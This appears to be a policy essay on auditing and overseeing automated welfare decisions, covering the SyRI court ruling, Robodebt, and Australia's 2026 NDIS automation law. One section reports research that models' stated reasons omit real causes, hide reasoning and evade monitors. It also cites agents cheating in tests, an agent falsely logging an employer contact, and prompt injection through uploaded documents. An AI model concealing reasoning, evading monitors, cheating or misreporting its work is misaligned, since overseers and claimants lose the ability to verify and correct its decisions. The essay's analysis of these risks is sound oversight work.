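Most people who receive a wrong decision may never appeal, so an agency that receives few appeals may wrongly conclude that it makes few mistakes. The aged care review figures showed that the same number of successful reviews could result from very different error rates.

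Changes over time can be just as misleading. Suppose an agency issues 2,000 false debts every year, and 20 per cent of the people affected appeal and win, so it corrects 400 debts. It then replaces its paper form with an online one that many people cannot use, and the share who appeal and win falls to 10 per cent. The next year the agency corrects only 200 debts and could report that proven errors have halved, although it still issued 2,000 false debts.

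The people who appeal also differ from those who don't. Say that half of the 2,000 people have stable homes and good health, and the rest are homeless, seriously ill or unable to read the letter. If 35 per cent of the first group appeal but only 5 per cent of the second, the agency corrects 350 debts in the first group and 50 in the second. Someone judging the program by its appeals would conclude that it makes seven times as many mistakes about people with stable lives, although both groups received the same number of false debts.

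Appeals are even less likely to reveal small errors. If a program overcharges 100,000 people by $15 each, hardly anyone will spend an afternoon objecting, and the agency will collect nearly $1.5 million it isn't owed.

Random audits can fill these gaps. Independent reviewers take the kind of random sample needed for testing before launch and redo each decision in it, whether or not anyone has complained. They should draw the sample from all the debts the agency issued, including any it later withdrew. If the agency issues 50,000 debts a year and the reviewers find 40 false debts in a sample of 1,000, about 2,000 of the year's debts are probably false.

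Comparing that estimate with the number of successful appeals also shows what share of the errors the appeal process corrects. If 400 people had their debts corrected on appeal, the process caught about a fifth of the errors. Because the estimate comes from a sample, the true share is probably between 15 and 28 per cent. If an agency published this share every year, it could no longer present a fall in appeals as an improvement in accuracy.

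Appeals are still useful for finding the rare faults that random samples usually miss. Someone billed for another person's debt will notice immediately, and a single appeal may reveal a fault that no auditor had thought to look for.

### How a court ended SyRI

People can only appeal if they know that something has happened to them. The Dutch government's fraud-detection system SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, "system risk indication") gave most people no chance to find out. From January 2014, when its legal basis took effect, municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies and other public bodies could ask the minister for social affairs to link their records and look for signs of fraud.

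The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how SyRI worked. It could use 17 categories of data, including records of people's work, taxes, property and housing. One organisation combined the files and replaced names with codes. A risk model then gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate examined the cases that scored above a threshold and removed those they considered mistaken. The ministry sent the participating agencies a "risk report" on each remaining person, meaning the person was worth investigating. It could keep these reports for two years, and the police could ask for them.

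The government had to announce each project in its official gazette, but it did not have to tell people that it had processed their data or issued a report on them. People could ask whether they were in the register of reports, but few would have known to ask. The government ran five projects under the law, all in what it considered problem neighbourhoods.

AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) reports that the government had introduced SyRI despite major objections from two other watchdogs, the Dutch Data Protection Authority and the Council of State. The Council of State, which advises on proposed laws as well as deciding cases, had warned in 2014 that it was hard to think of any personal data SyRI could not use. In 2019, after residents protested, Rotterdam's mayor stopped a project there because of doubts about its legal basis.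 According to Privacy First, one of the groups that challenged SyRI in court, the newspaper *de Volkskrant* revealed in June of that year that the system had not found a single fraudster.

A coalition of civil rights groups sued the state in March 2018, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. They argued that the legislation itself violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, so they did not have to find someone whom SyRI had wrongly reported. Finding such a person would have been very difficult because the government told almost nobody that they had been reported. The court ruled the claims of two private individuals inadmissible but allowed most of the organisations to proceed.

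The state said that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts and did not learn or make predictions. But it refused to show The Hague District Court the risk model or the warning signs, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court said it therefore could not check whether the state's description was correct.

The court accepted much of the state's case. It agreed that fighting fraud was important enough to justify some intrusion into private life, and it did not require proof that SyRI was effective. It also did not find that SyRI had discriminated. But it saw a risk that the system would link people to fraud because they were poor or had an immigrant background, and nobody outside the government could tell whether the safeguards were enough to prevent this.

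The state lost because it kept the method secret and had no adequate checks to make up for the secrecy. No independent body reviewed projects before they started. A steering group gave non-binding advice, but its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The Data Protection Authority had only a general power to monitor SyRI afterwards. In effect, the court required the state to justify the intrusion, rather than requiring citizens to prove that a hidden model had harmed them.

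On 5 February 2020 the Dutch court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, called it one of the first times a court anywhere had stopped such a system, according to Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). The government did not appeal, but IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* describes the immediate effects as limited.

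The SyRI case shows how hard it is to end a system through the courts. The ruling came six years after the law took effect and almost two years after the groups sued. The court ordered the state to pay them €3,250.51 in costs, which would hardly cover two years of legal work, so a case like this depends on groups that can find money or lawyers elsewhere. The court also refused to order the state to publish the risk models or destroy all the data. The ruling covered only the SyRI legislation and did not affect the tax authority's childcare model.

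The government was also free to propose new laws, and within months it was promoting a data-sharing bill that the coalition called "Super SyRI" (Privacy First's *SyRI coalition exhorts cabinet*). The law took effect in March 2025. The government says it covers four existing partnerships that deal with matters such as organised crime, money laundering and people with complex care needs (Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024)). Its purpose is narrower than the nickname suggests, but the partnerships can still combine sensitive records from several organisations.

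### Which watchdogs can stop a harmful system?

SyRI's critics included two official watchdogs with relevant expertise, but it took a court to stop the system. Few watchdogs combine the ability to find a technical fault with the power to do something about it:

| Watchdog | Main powers | Independence | Technical skill | Can it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Investigates complaints and recommends changes | Separate from the agency, but often relies on its cooperation | Usually limited | No |
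| Audit office | Examines records and reports to parliament | Strong, and chooses its own subjects | Strong on sampling and finance, less so on software | No |
| Data protection authority | Inspects the use of personal data and issues fines | Usually strong | Varies | Yes in the EU, if the use of data is unlawful |
| Court | Decides whether a system or decision is lawful | Strong | Depends on the evidence it receives | Yes, if someone sues |
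| Dedicated ADM auditor | Would test and monitor systems continuously | Would depend on its funding and appointments | Should be strong | Only if the law gives it that power |

Claimants can complain to an ombudsman for free and without a lawyer. But when Australia's Ombudsman recommended an override for the aged care tool, the department could simply "note" the recommendation. The Robodebt Royal Commission proposed giving the Ombudsman an information-gathering power that the Auditor-General already has. That power would help investigators find the facts, but it would not make an agency act on them.

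Audit offices are well suited to checking random samples, but they cover many subjects and may reach a particular program only once in several years. A data protection authority can act faster. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency stopped using its fraud model during the Swedish authority's inspection, before any decision. These authorities oversee only the use of personal data, however, so the Dutch one could object to the childcare model's use of nationality but not to the "all or nothing" rule that ruined families.

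Courts have the most power, but they can use it only when someone brings a case. An agency may be able to end the case by withdrawing that person's debt. Judges can also be wrong for a long time, as the Dutch administrative courts were about childcare benefits.

A dedicated auditor could find faults earlier, but Recommendation 17.2 did not mention a power to stop a system. If the proposed body had found the fault in income averaging during Robodebt's first month, it would still have had to persuade a department that was already ignoring legal advice. Chaney would accept an existing body such as the Ombudsman in this role if it had enough money and power to enforce the rules.

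An auditor could have a limited power to suspend a program. If a random audit found more errors than an agreed limit, the auditor could stop the agency from issuing new debts or refusals for 28 days, and the agency could ask a court to lift the suspension. If the suspension proved mistaken, the agency would collect some valid debts a month late. The auditor should not be able to stop benefit payments, because that would punish claimants. During a suspension, staff would have to decide urgent claims by hand.

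### Do registers and disclosure duties help?

Watchdogs and claimants first need to know that a system exists. Governments have tried to help by publishing registers of automated systems and requiring agencies to disclose their use of automation. These registers and disclosures are useful if they cover every important system, describe each one accurately and give outsiders enough information to find a fault.

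The Dutch algorithm register has had inaccurate entries, including Amsterdam's misleading one for Smart Check. An agency that writes its own entry has little reason to add bad news, so a register should link each system to its latest audit and to any court rulings about it.

Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies answer more searching questions, including what the risks are and whether they needed an algorithm at all. Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024) records that in December the minister Baroness Jones described the standard as mandatory for all departments under government policy, but not by law. She said that keeping it out of law made it easier to test and improve, and she opposed a bill that would have required a public record and an impact assessment before a public authority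 used such a system.

Flexibility is a reasonable aim for a new standard, but a claimant harmed by an unlisted program cannot argue that there was a statutory duty to list it. The standard was only a recommendation for public bodies outside central government, so a local council could leave out a program it used to check housing benefit claims. Jones also acknowledged that large organisations found it difficult to identify all their algorithmic tools, so the public can hardly assume that a department's published list is complete.

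The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees privacy and freedom of information, checked what an ordinary person could find out about government agencies' use of automated decisions. In October 2025 its staff searched the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, published in January 2026, found that only four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions. Nine others mentioned automation without saying whether they used it, and ten did not mention it. None of the 23 had published a policy on automated decisions.

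Outside sources such as news reports suggested that, besides the four agencies that disclosed automated decision-making, two more were probably using it. The OAIC did not ask any of the agencies, so it could not establish how many others were. The share of agencies using automation that disclosed it could therefore be anywhere from 17 per cent, if all 23 used it, to two-thirds, if only those six did. The OAIC's method fairly tested what the public could learn, but a regulator would have to inspect the agencies' systems to measure how complete the disclosures were. The Medical Republic's *Automated decision-making transparency slammed by OAIC* notes that the review did not name the agencies, which made it harder for journalists and claimants to press them for answers.

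Australia's freedom of information law already gives agencies a reason to publish their rules. Under section 10, an agency must not disadvantage someone by applying an unpublished rule if the person could lawfully have avoided the harm had they known about it. A Robodebt recipient might have argued that they would have kept their payslips if the department had told them it would average their income, but they would first have had to discover the rule.

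From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require government agencies and larger companies to say in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use and what kinds of significant decisions the programs make or substantially help to make. This duty covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI, so it would have applied to Robodebt. But OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) explains that the duty gives people no right to challenge a decision or request information, and does not require organisations to notify the people affected.

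If the only requirement were to disclose automation in a privacy policy, the department that ran Robodebt could probably have complied with one true sentence saying that it used tax and income records to calculate overpayments, without mentioning averaging. A Western Australian law that took effect in July 2026 is stronger. It requires organisations to notify people about significant automated decisions, explain on request how the automation works, and let people ask for a human to intervene. A notice that arrives with the decision is much more useful than a paragraph in a privacy policy that the claimant has no reason to open.

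The OAIC published guidance on the new federal duty in September 2026 (*New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*, 2026). On 3 December it used new powers to issue infringement and compliance notices for the first time (OAIC, 2026). The notices cannot have concerned the disclosure duty, which had not yet begun, but they show that the regulator is willing to do more than give advice.

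Most claimants will never read a register or a privacy policy, so disclosures help them mainly through other people who do. The APS AI Tracker website compares successive versions of Australian agencies' statements about AI. Its page *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* recorded on 23 October 2026 that the OAIC had rewritten its own statement, which had previously said that the office did not use AI for any of its functions. The new version listed uses such as summarising documents and managing cases. It also had a row of Xs where the date of the update should have been. The mistake was harmless, but it suggests that even a transparency regulator can benefit from outside checks.

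### Cost, secrecy and weak watchdogs

Random audits are fairly cheap, since three officers could recheck 1,000 decisions in a year. Appeals cost more, and Chaney accepts that a large number of them could burden the government. One of her constituents wanted a way to "qualify" appeals so that people could not challenge every decision. A fee or a long form would reduce the number of appeals, but it would deter poor and ill people first.

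The agency's own decisions also affect the number of appeals. If it sends 20,000 notices a week, a tenth of the recipients appeal and each appeal takes two hours, it needs about 130 officers. An agency should budget for those officers and send fewer notices if it cannot afford them. Correcting a common fault for everyone it affects also saves work, since those people no longer need to appeal. Delay is a smaller problem if the parties can settle the part they agree on. A claimant who accepts $300 of a $2,400 debt can pay that amount while a reviewer considers the rest.

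Secrecy can protect some methods of detecting fraud. For instance, an earlier Dutch project in 65 municipalities compared welfare recipients' water use with their stated living arrangements. Someone who knew about the check could leave a tap running to evade it. But this does not justify hiding the rules that determine how much a person should receive or repay, because people who learn and follow those rules are doing what the agency wants.

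When fraud indicators must stay secret, an agency can show the full model to an independent auditor and publish the results, including how often the model wrongly selects people from different groups. The Hague court left room for this when it said that further legal safeguards might compensate for the lack of public insight into SyRI. The agency can also check some cases at random, which nobody can avoid by learning the indicators. Chaney would let agencies withhold details that people could exploit, but wants to keep such exceptions to a minimum.

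Watchdogs may also fail. The departments that ran Robodebt misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and the Dutch government went ahead with SyRI despite official objections. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a legal duty for agency heads and staff to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman. It also recommended that the Ombudsman log its communications with an agency under investigation, which would make it easier to discover attempts to negotiate a report's contents. To make a watchdog harder to ignore, the law could require the agency to answer each recommendation publicly within a fixed time and give evidence for rejecting any of them.

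An auditor who needs the agency to renew a contract has a reason to soften criticism, so parliament should provide the funding and auditors should serve fixed terms. Frequent changes have a drawback, because a new auditor needs time to understand a complicated system. Overlapping terms would preserve some knowledge of the system when an auditor leaves.

Having several watchdogs gives some protection if one fails. If three watchdogs investigate separately and each would miss a particular fault half the time, all three would miss it only one time in eight. The protection is weaker when they rely on one another's findings. Anyone who relied on the Ombudsman's 2017 report about Robodebt, for example, repeated its mistake. Each watchdog should therefore examine some of the original evidence itself, such as the legal advice and a sample of claimants' files, even when another has already approved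 the system.

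## Do the same safeguards hold for more capable AI?

Random audits work on any kind of software, because reviewers need only the decision and the evidence about the claimant. Other safeguards rely on features of simple programs that language models lack. A welfare lawyer who saw Robodebt's averaging rule could have predicted the debts it would produce, but nobody can predict a language model's decisions by reading the billions of numbers inside it. But language models could do work that agencies have treated as too expensive, such as getting real pay records for every disputed debt.

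### What benefit agencies use now

The best-documented systems in live use are still rule-based programs and fraud-scoring models. Australia's National Disability Insurance Agency handles more than 660,000 payment claims a day. Computers help with many of them, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The French family benefits agency's monthly risk scores come from a statistical model, not a language model.

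Governments have mostly introduced language models through office tools and trials. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears appeals against Australian government decisions, disclosed a staff trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in June 2026 and banned public AI tools, according to APS AI Tracker's *Administrative Review Tribunal*. In Britain, ministers had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes for the welfare system by January 2025, according to Booth's *AI prototypes for UK welfare system dropped as officials lament 'false starts'* in The Guardian. Nevada's unemployment agency planned to go further in 2024, with a Google system that would read transcripts of appeal hearings and recommend rulings for an official to approve, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

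The British and American examples predate the current models, and agencies may use language models more than they disclose. Even a tool that only summarises evidence can determine the outcome of a case. If it reduces a 200-page medical file to two pages and leaves out the one report that supports the claim, an official who reads only the summary will refuse the claim in good faith.

### A law that automates discretion

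Robodebt automated a calculation, whereas a 2026 law allows Australia's disability agency to automate judgement as well. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that the Senate passed the law on 18 August, the House of Representatives agreed the next day, and it received royal assent on 20 August. It is in force as Act No. 66 of 2026, the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026).

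In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) reported that Australian statutes already contained 46 provisions letting computers make decisions by 2024, but they knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly covered discretionary decisions. A UTS commentary (2026) argued that automating these is more dangerous than automating routine decisions because they have no single right answer.

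The Act lets the agency's chief executive use programs to exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a "state of mind", such as being satisfied that a claim meets the rules. The chief executive must first publish a standard operating procedure that lists circumstances and the answer, such as yes or no, that always follows from each. Any other case goes to an official. In the department's example, a program could approve a claim for equipment if the item costs less than a set amount, is on an approved list and fits the person's plan.

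On this account, the Act turns the easy part of a discretion into fixed rules and leaves the hard part to people. But the line between the two depends on what software can do, because a circumstance qualifies for a fixed rule if it is objective enough for a program to establish whether it exists. An older program could not have worked out from a bundle of letters whether a therapist had recommended daily help. A language model can read the letters and give an answer, though it will sometimes be wrong. As models improve, the agency could treat more circumstances as objective without any change to the Act. The published procedure would still look like a simple rule, even though the result depended on a model's judgment about the facts.

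The Act's own list of provisions is short and mostly covers payment claims. UTS warned that the bill would allow programs to decide people's support needs, though this could happen only if the minister added the relevant provisions. The department says it left them out because it had not worked out whether or how to automate them. Parliament can overturn such an addition but not a standard operating procedure. The agency has to publish a proposed procedure only seven days before making it, which gives disability groups little time to find a fault.

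Only the chief executive can use the Act's power to replace a program's decision with a better one, and the Act forbids delegating that power. If programs wrongly rejected one in 1,000 of the agency's daily claims, the chief executive would have about 660 mistakes to correct every day. Brennan and colleagues wanted ordinary officers to have this power. People can still seek merits review of an automated decision if they could have sought it had an official made the decision, but the Act creates no new right to it.

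The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to keep the programs within the law, and any notice the law already requires must disclose that a program made the decision. Breaching either duty does not invalidate the decision. The department wants certainty for the thousands of decisions that programs make each day, and it points out that courts can still review the decisions. Its concern is reasonable for payments, since a technical fault in a notice should not put someone's carer out of work. It is less convincing for refusals, because the person refused would benefit if the decision were invalid.

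Parliament improved the rules on debts. National Legal Aid had told a Senate inquiry that people had no right of review if the agency wrongly raised an NDIS debt, according to abilityNEWS's *Lawyers demand the right to challenge NDIS automations*. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) explains that the agency must now say why a debt exists, give participants 28 days to respond, and give reasons if it then decides to recover the money. People without the required records can offer other evidence. These changes would have helped many Robodebt recipients, but the department's summary does not mention a new right of review.

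### Rules and reasons

If an agency uses a language model, publishing the model's decisions on invented case files would be more informative than publishing its instructions. An outsider can't predict what the model will decide from an instruction to "give proper weight to medical evidence", but a lawyer could see from the published decisions how it treats a missing receipt or two doctors who disagree. The agency could also run the model several times on each real file. If the model approved a claim seven times and refused it three times on the same evidence, that would show that the case is close and that an official should decide it.

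Experiments show that a model's written reasons can omit what caused its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A for new questions, but the pattern did not appear in their explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions. When the hints changed the models' answers, they appeared in the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent of the time and of DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

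Those models are old now, but newer ones are not necessarily easier to check. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models more often solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what that reasoning reveals when asked to. Some recent models, when told to break out of weak test environments, also more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

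Only some of this applies to benefits. No welfare agency would tell its model to evade a monitor, and reading a therapist's letter is easier than solving the problems in such tests. The loss of visible reasoning matters more, because an auditor checking why a model refused a claim may find no record of its reasoning and have to rely on the claim file and the decision.

A stated reason is still useful when someone can check it. If a model refuses a claim and cites page 14 of a report as evidence that the applicant can shower alone, the claimant can read that page. If the page shows something else, the refusal fails, whatever caused the model to give that reason. Officials also sometimes give reasons that differ from their real ones, and courts have long had to judge the stated reasons against the evidence.

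A model can give a true reason for a refusal and still discriminate, because it might search harder for grounds to refuse people from one country. An agency can test for this by changing only the nationality in 1,000 files, running them again and counting the decisions that change, which it could never do with a caseworker. It should also alter names, addresses and other indirect clues to nationality.

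### Tests, updates and reviewers

An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps, such as searching records, sending a letter and updating a file. Testing only its final answers may miss mistakes in the earlier steps. Suppose an agency tells an agent to contact the employer before closing a file. The agent might record the contact without making it, and checking the final debt would not reveal this if the debt happened to be correct. To catch the mistake, an auditor would need to compare the agent's notes with the agency's phone and email records.

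The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. These rates differ so much that a good result for one model is no reason to trust another, even on the same task. They don't predict how many false debts an agency would issue, because its tasks, instructions and controls will differ from Gray Swan's.

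A vendor's update can therefore leave an agency running a system it has not tested. If reviewers have already spent 1,200 hours working out the right answers for 300 files, the agency can quickly run the new version on them. But engineers may have adjusted the model until it passed on those files, so the agency also needs fresh ones. Working out the answers for 50 new files would take another 200 hours, and finding no errors among them would rule out only error rates above about 6 per cent. An agency should require the vendor to keep the old version available until the new one passes.

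Language models may also make human review less effective. People often follow a computer's wrong suggestion, and a model can now support that suggestion with three pages of clear argument. A detailed decision used to be some evidence that an official had read the file, because writing it took hours, but a model can write one just as detailed after overlooking half the evidence.

Officials could also lose the ability to write a decision without help. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes concerns about "cognitive surrender" among students, who may fail to learn skills when language models do their assignments. A new caseworker who only ever approves drafts is in much the same position, though an experienced one is not. This is another reason for officials to decide some cases without seeing the program's answer.

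People can also more plausibly blame a more capable system for their own decisions. Laura Davy, writing in Healthed, uses the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from a morally serious decision by attributing it to an algorithm. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) argues that AI does not have to be superintelligent to serve as such an excuse. The disability Act handles this problem well in law by treating every decision a program makes as the chief executive's own.

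### What better AI could do for claimants

Capable AI could remove one of the main excuses for Robodebt, the cost of checking real pay records. A language model can read payslips and bank statements in almost any layout, match the payments to fortnights and draft requests to employers for missing records. If collecting this evidence becomes cheap, an agency has little justification for guessing and leaving the claimant to disprove the guess.

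The same tools could find money that agencies owe. Brennan and colleagues cite an audit estimating that Australia's pension calculation system underpaid people by A$1.33 billion and overpaid them by A$3.67 billion between July 2021 and June 2024. Pensioners are unlikely to notice an underpayment of a few dollars a fortnight, but a program that rechecks every file could detect it if the agency configured the program to look for underpayments.

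AI could also audit decisions on a scale that people cannot match. Suppose an agency has made 100,000 decisions, of which 2,000 are wrong. An AI auditor that flags 80 per cent of the wrong decisions and 2 per cent of the right ones would find 1,600 real errors and raise 1,960 false alarms. Reviewing these 3,560 files at four hours each would take 14,240 hours, or about nine officers working for a year, and could correct up to 1,600 decisions. If the officers reviewed the same number of files chosen at random, they would find only about 71 errors.

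An AI auditor works less well if it is the same model as the decision-maker, or has similar training. Both might misread the same kind of medical report, and the auditor would then approve the error every time. Human reviewers still need to check a random sample of decisions to estimate how many errors the auditor misses.

Mark Butler, the Australian health minister, has argued that automating basic administration will free public servants for work that needs human contact, according to Campaspe News' *Panel to probe NDIS as scheme hit with sweeping reforms*. That would help people who spend an hour on hold. But automation frees time for claimants only if the government keeps the staff, and the same reforms are meant to save A$37.8 billion over four years. The promise would be easier to check if the government published a minimum number of officials who deal with claimants.

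Claimants can use AI too. A language model can explain a refusal letter in Vietnamese, point out that the letter leaves out two payslips, and draft an objection the evening it arrives. This could help many of the people who now do nothing because they cannot understand the letter or afford a lawyer. It may also mislead them by inventing a legal rule or encouraging a hopeless case.

### More appeals than tribunals can hear

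Boughey observes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. The Fair Work Commission, which handles Australian workplace disputes, has said that AI-assisted claims helped drive a 70 per cent rise in its workload over three years (The Next Web, *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*). Workplace claims differ from benefit appeals, but people in both often have no lawyer.

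People in England and Wales made 2,630 applications for judicial review in the first half of 2026, compared with 2,953 in all of 2024 (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026, *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*). Applications grew most sharply in a category that includes social security, housing and planning. Mr Justice Chamberlain, who heads the court that hears these cases, suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file them. Nobody has yet shown this, and the number of cases has risen and fallen before for other reasons. Guy and Tomlinson suggest checking whether judges now reject a higher share of claims at the first stage, which might mean that more of them are weak.

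A higher rejection rate would not prove that AI was making justice worse. In the earlier example, without AI, 400 of the 2,000 people with false debts appealed and won. Suppose that 480 people with valid debts also appealed, and that with AI the appeals rise to 1,200 from people with false debts and 4,800 from people with valid ones. If the tribunal decides every case correctly, the share of successful appeals falls from 45 to 20 per cent, yet three times as many people get a false debt cancelled. But the tribunal now has 6,000 cases instead of 880, and if its staff does not grow, people with false debts may wait years.

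The Administrative Review Tribunal has adopted procedural instructions, called a practice direction, on using generative AI in its cases. Carolino (2026) reports in *Administrative Review Tribunal adopts practice direction on generative AI use in proceedings* that lawyers who breach their professional obligations may face regulatory action. Such rules can discourage invented cases and needless length, but they do little to reduce the number of appeals. Tribunals could also use AI themselves to sort documents or find similar cases. Administrative Law Matters' *New Paper* introduces a "fairly optimistic" argument that tribunals may be an unusually good place to experiment with AI, even for someone with reservations about its use in the daily work of government.

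The most effective remedy is for the agency to make fewer wrong refusals. AI makes it easier both to refuse a claim and to contest the refusal, so an agency that automates its refusals may only move the work to a tribunal.

### One disability claim, two designs

Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis asks for help with showering three mornings a week. Her symptoms vary from day to day. Her doctor wrote in a recent letter that she is "independent with personal care". An occupational therapist who visited twice found she needed help on one of the two days, and her diary records two falls. An AI system reads all of this, gives the most weight to the doctor's letter because it is the newest, and concludes that she does not qualify.

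In the first design, the AI decides and she can appeal afterwards. She receives a polite refusal that quotes the doctor accurately, and she may believe it settles the matter. If she appeals and the review takes 90 days, she will go without help on nearly 40 mornings even if she wins. The reviewer also starts from a decision with persuasive reasons, which may make the therapist's report seem less important than it is.

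In the second design, the AI may grant a claim but must refer any refusal to an official. It gives the official the relevant passages for and against, with page numbers, but no recommendation or draft. The official rings the doctor, who explains that the letter was based on a short appointment on a good day and that they never discussed showering. The official approves the claim.

The official might also have made the wrong decision, so comparing the designs requires looking at many claims. Suppose 700 of 1,000 applicants qualify. The AI correctly approves 600 of them, wrongly approves 15 other people, and would refuse the remaining 385, including 100 who qualify. Suppose also that a fifth of those who receive a wrong refusal appeal and win. Officials who review properly take four hours per file and correct 80 of the 100 wrong refusals, while those who rubber-stamp take five minutes per file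 and correct ten.

| | AI decides, with an appeal afterwards | AI grants or refers, and officials review properly | AI grants or refers, and officials rubber-stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals at first | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong refusals left after appeals | 80 | 16 | 72 |
| Officials' time on first decisions | None | 1,540 hours | 32 hours |

Proper review takes about 24 hours of work for each extra person who gets the right decision. That is a lot of work, but the total is still less than half the 4,000 hours officials would need to read every claim. Officials may also approve a few people who do not qualify. If officials merely rubber-stamp, the second design is hardly better than the first, so the agency would have to measure how often they approve the claims it refers to them.

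Brennan and colleagues similarly argued that, under the disability bill, programs generally should not exercise discretion unless doing so clearly benefits the person. An agency could get round a rule like this by calling a refusal something else. If the woman asks for three mornings and the AI grants one, it has refused two. The agency should start the one morning at once and send the rest of the claim to an official. Cutting or cancelling existing support is also a refusal, and leaving a referred claim in a queue for six months is one in practice.

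Automatic approval would attract fraud. People could use AI to write evidence that fits the approval criteria, or hide instructions to the model in the documents they upload. The agency could limit the value of automatic approvals, check a random sample of medical reports with the doctors who supposedly wrote them, and keep documents from changing the model's instructions. These precautions would not stop every false claim. They would be weakest for large payments to organised groups, so officials should approve those payments themselves.

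Sending every refusal to an official would be impractical, and some refusals need no judgement. If the disability agency rejected 2 per cent of its 660,000 daily claims and an official spent five minutes on each, the work would take 1,100 hours a day, or about 160 full-time staff. Many of these claims might just have the wrong date or exceed the person's remaining budget. A program can reasonably reject them if the notice identifies the problem and the person can correct it and resubmit that day.

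The grant-only rule is therefore best suited to decisions that depend on weighing evidence. In May 2026, Brennan and colleagues complained that every official example of automation under the disability bill was a rejection. The department's August memorandum includes automated approval of some claims for cheap equipment, with the rest going to an official. The chief executive could extend this design to every evaluative decision, without changing the Act, by issuing procedures that provide only for automated approvals.
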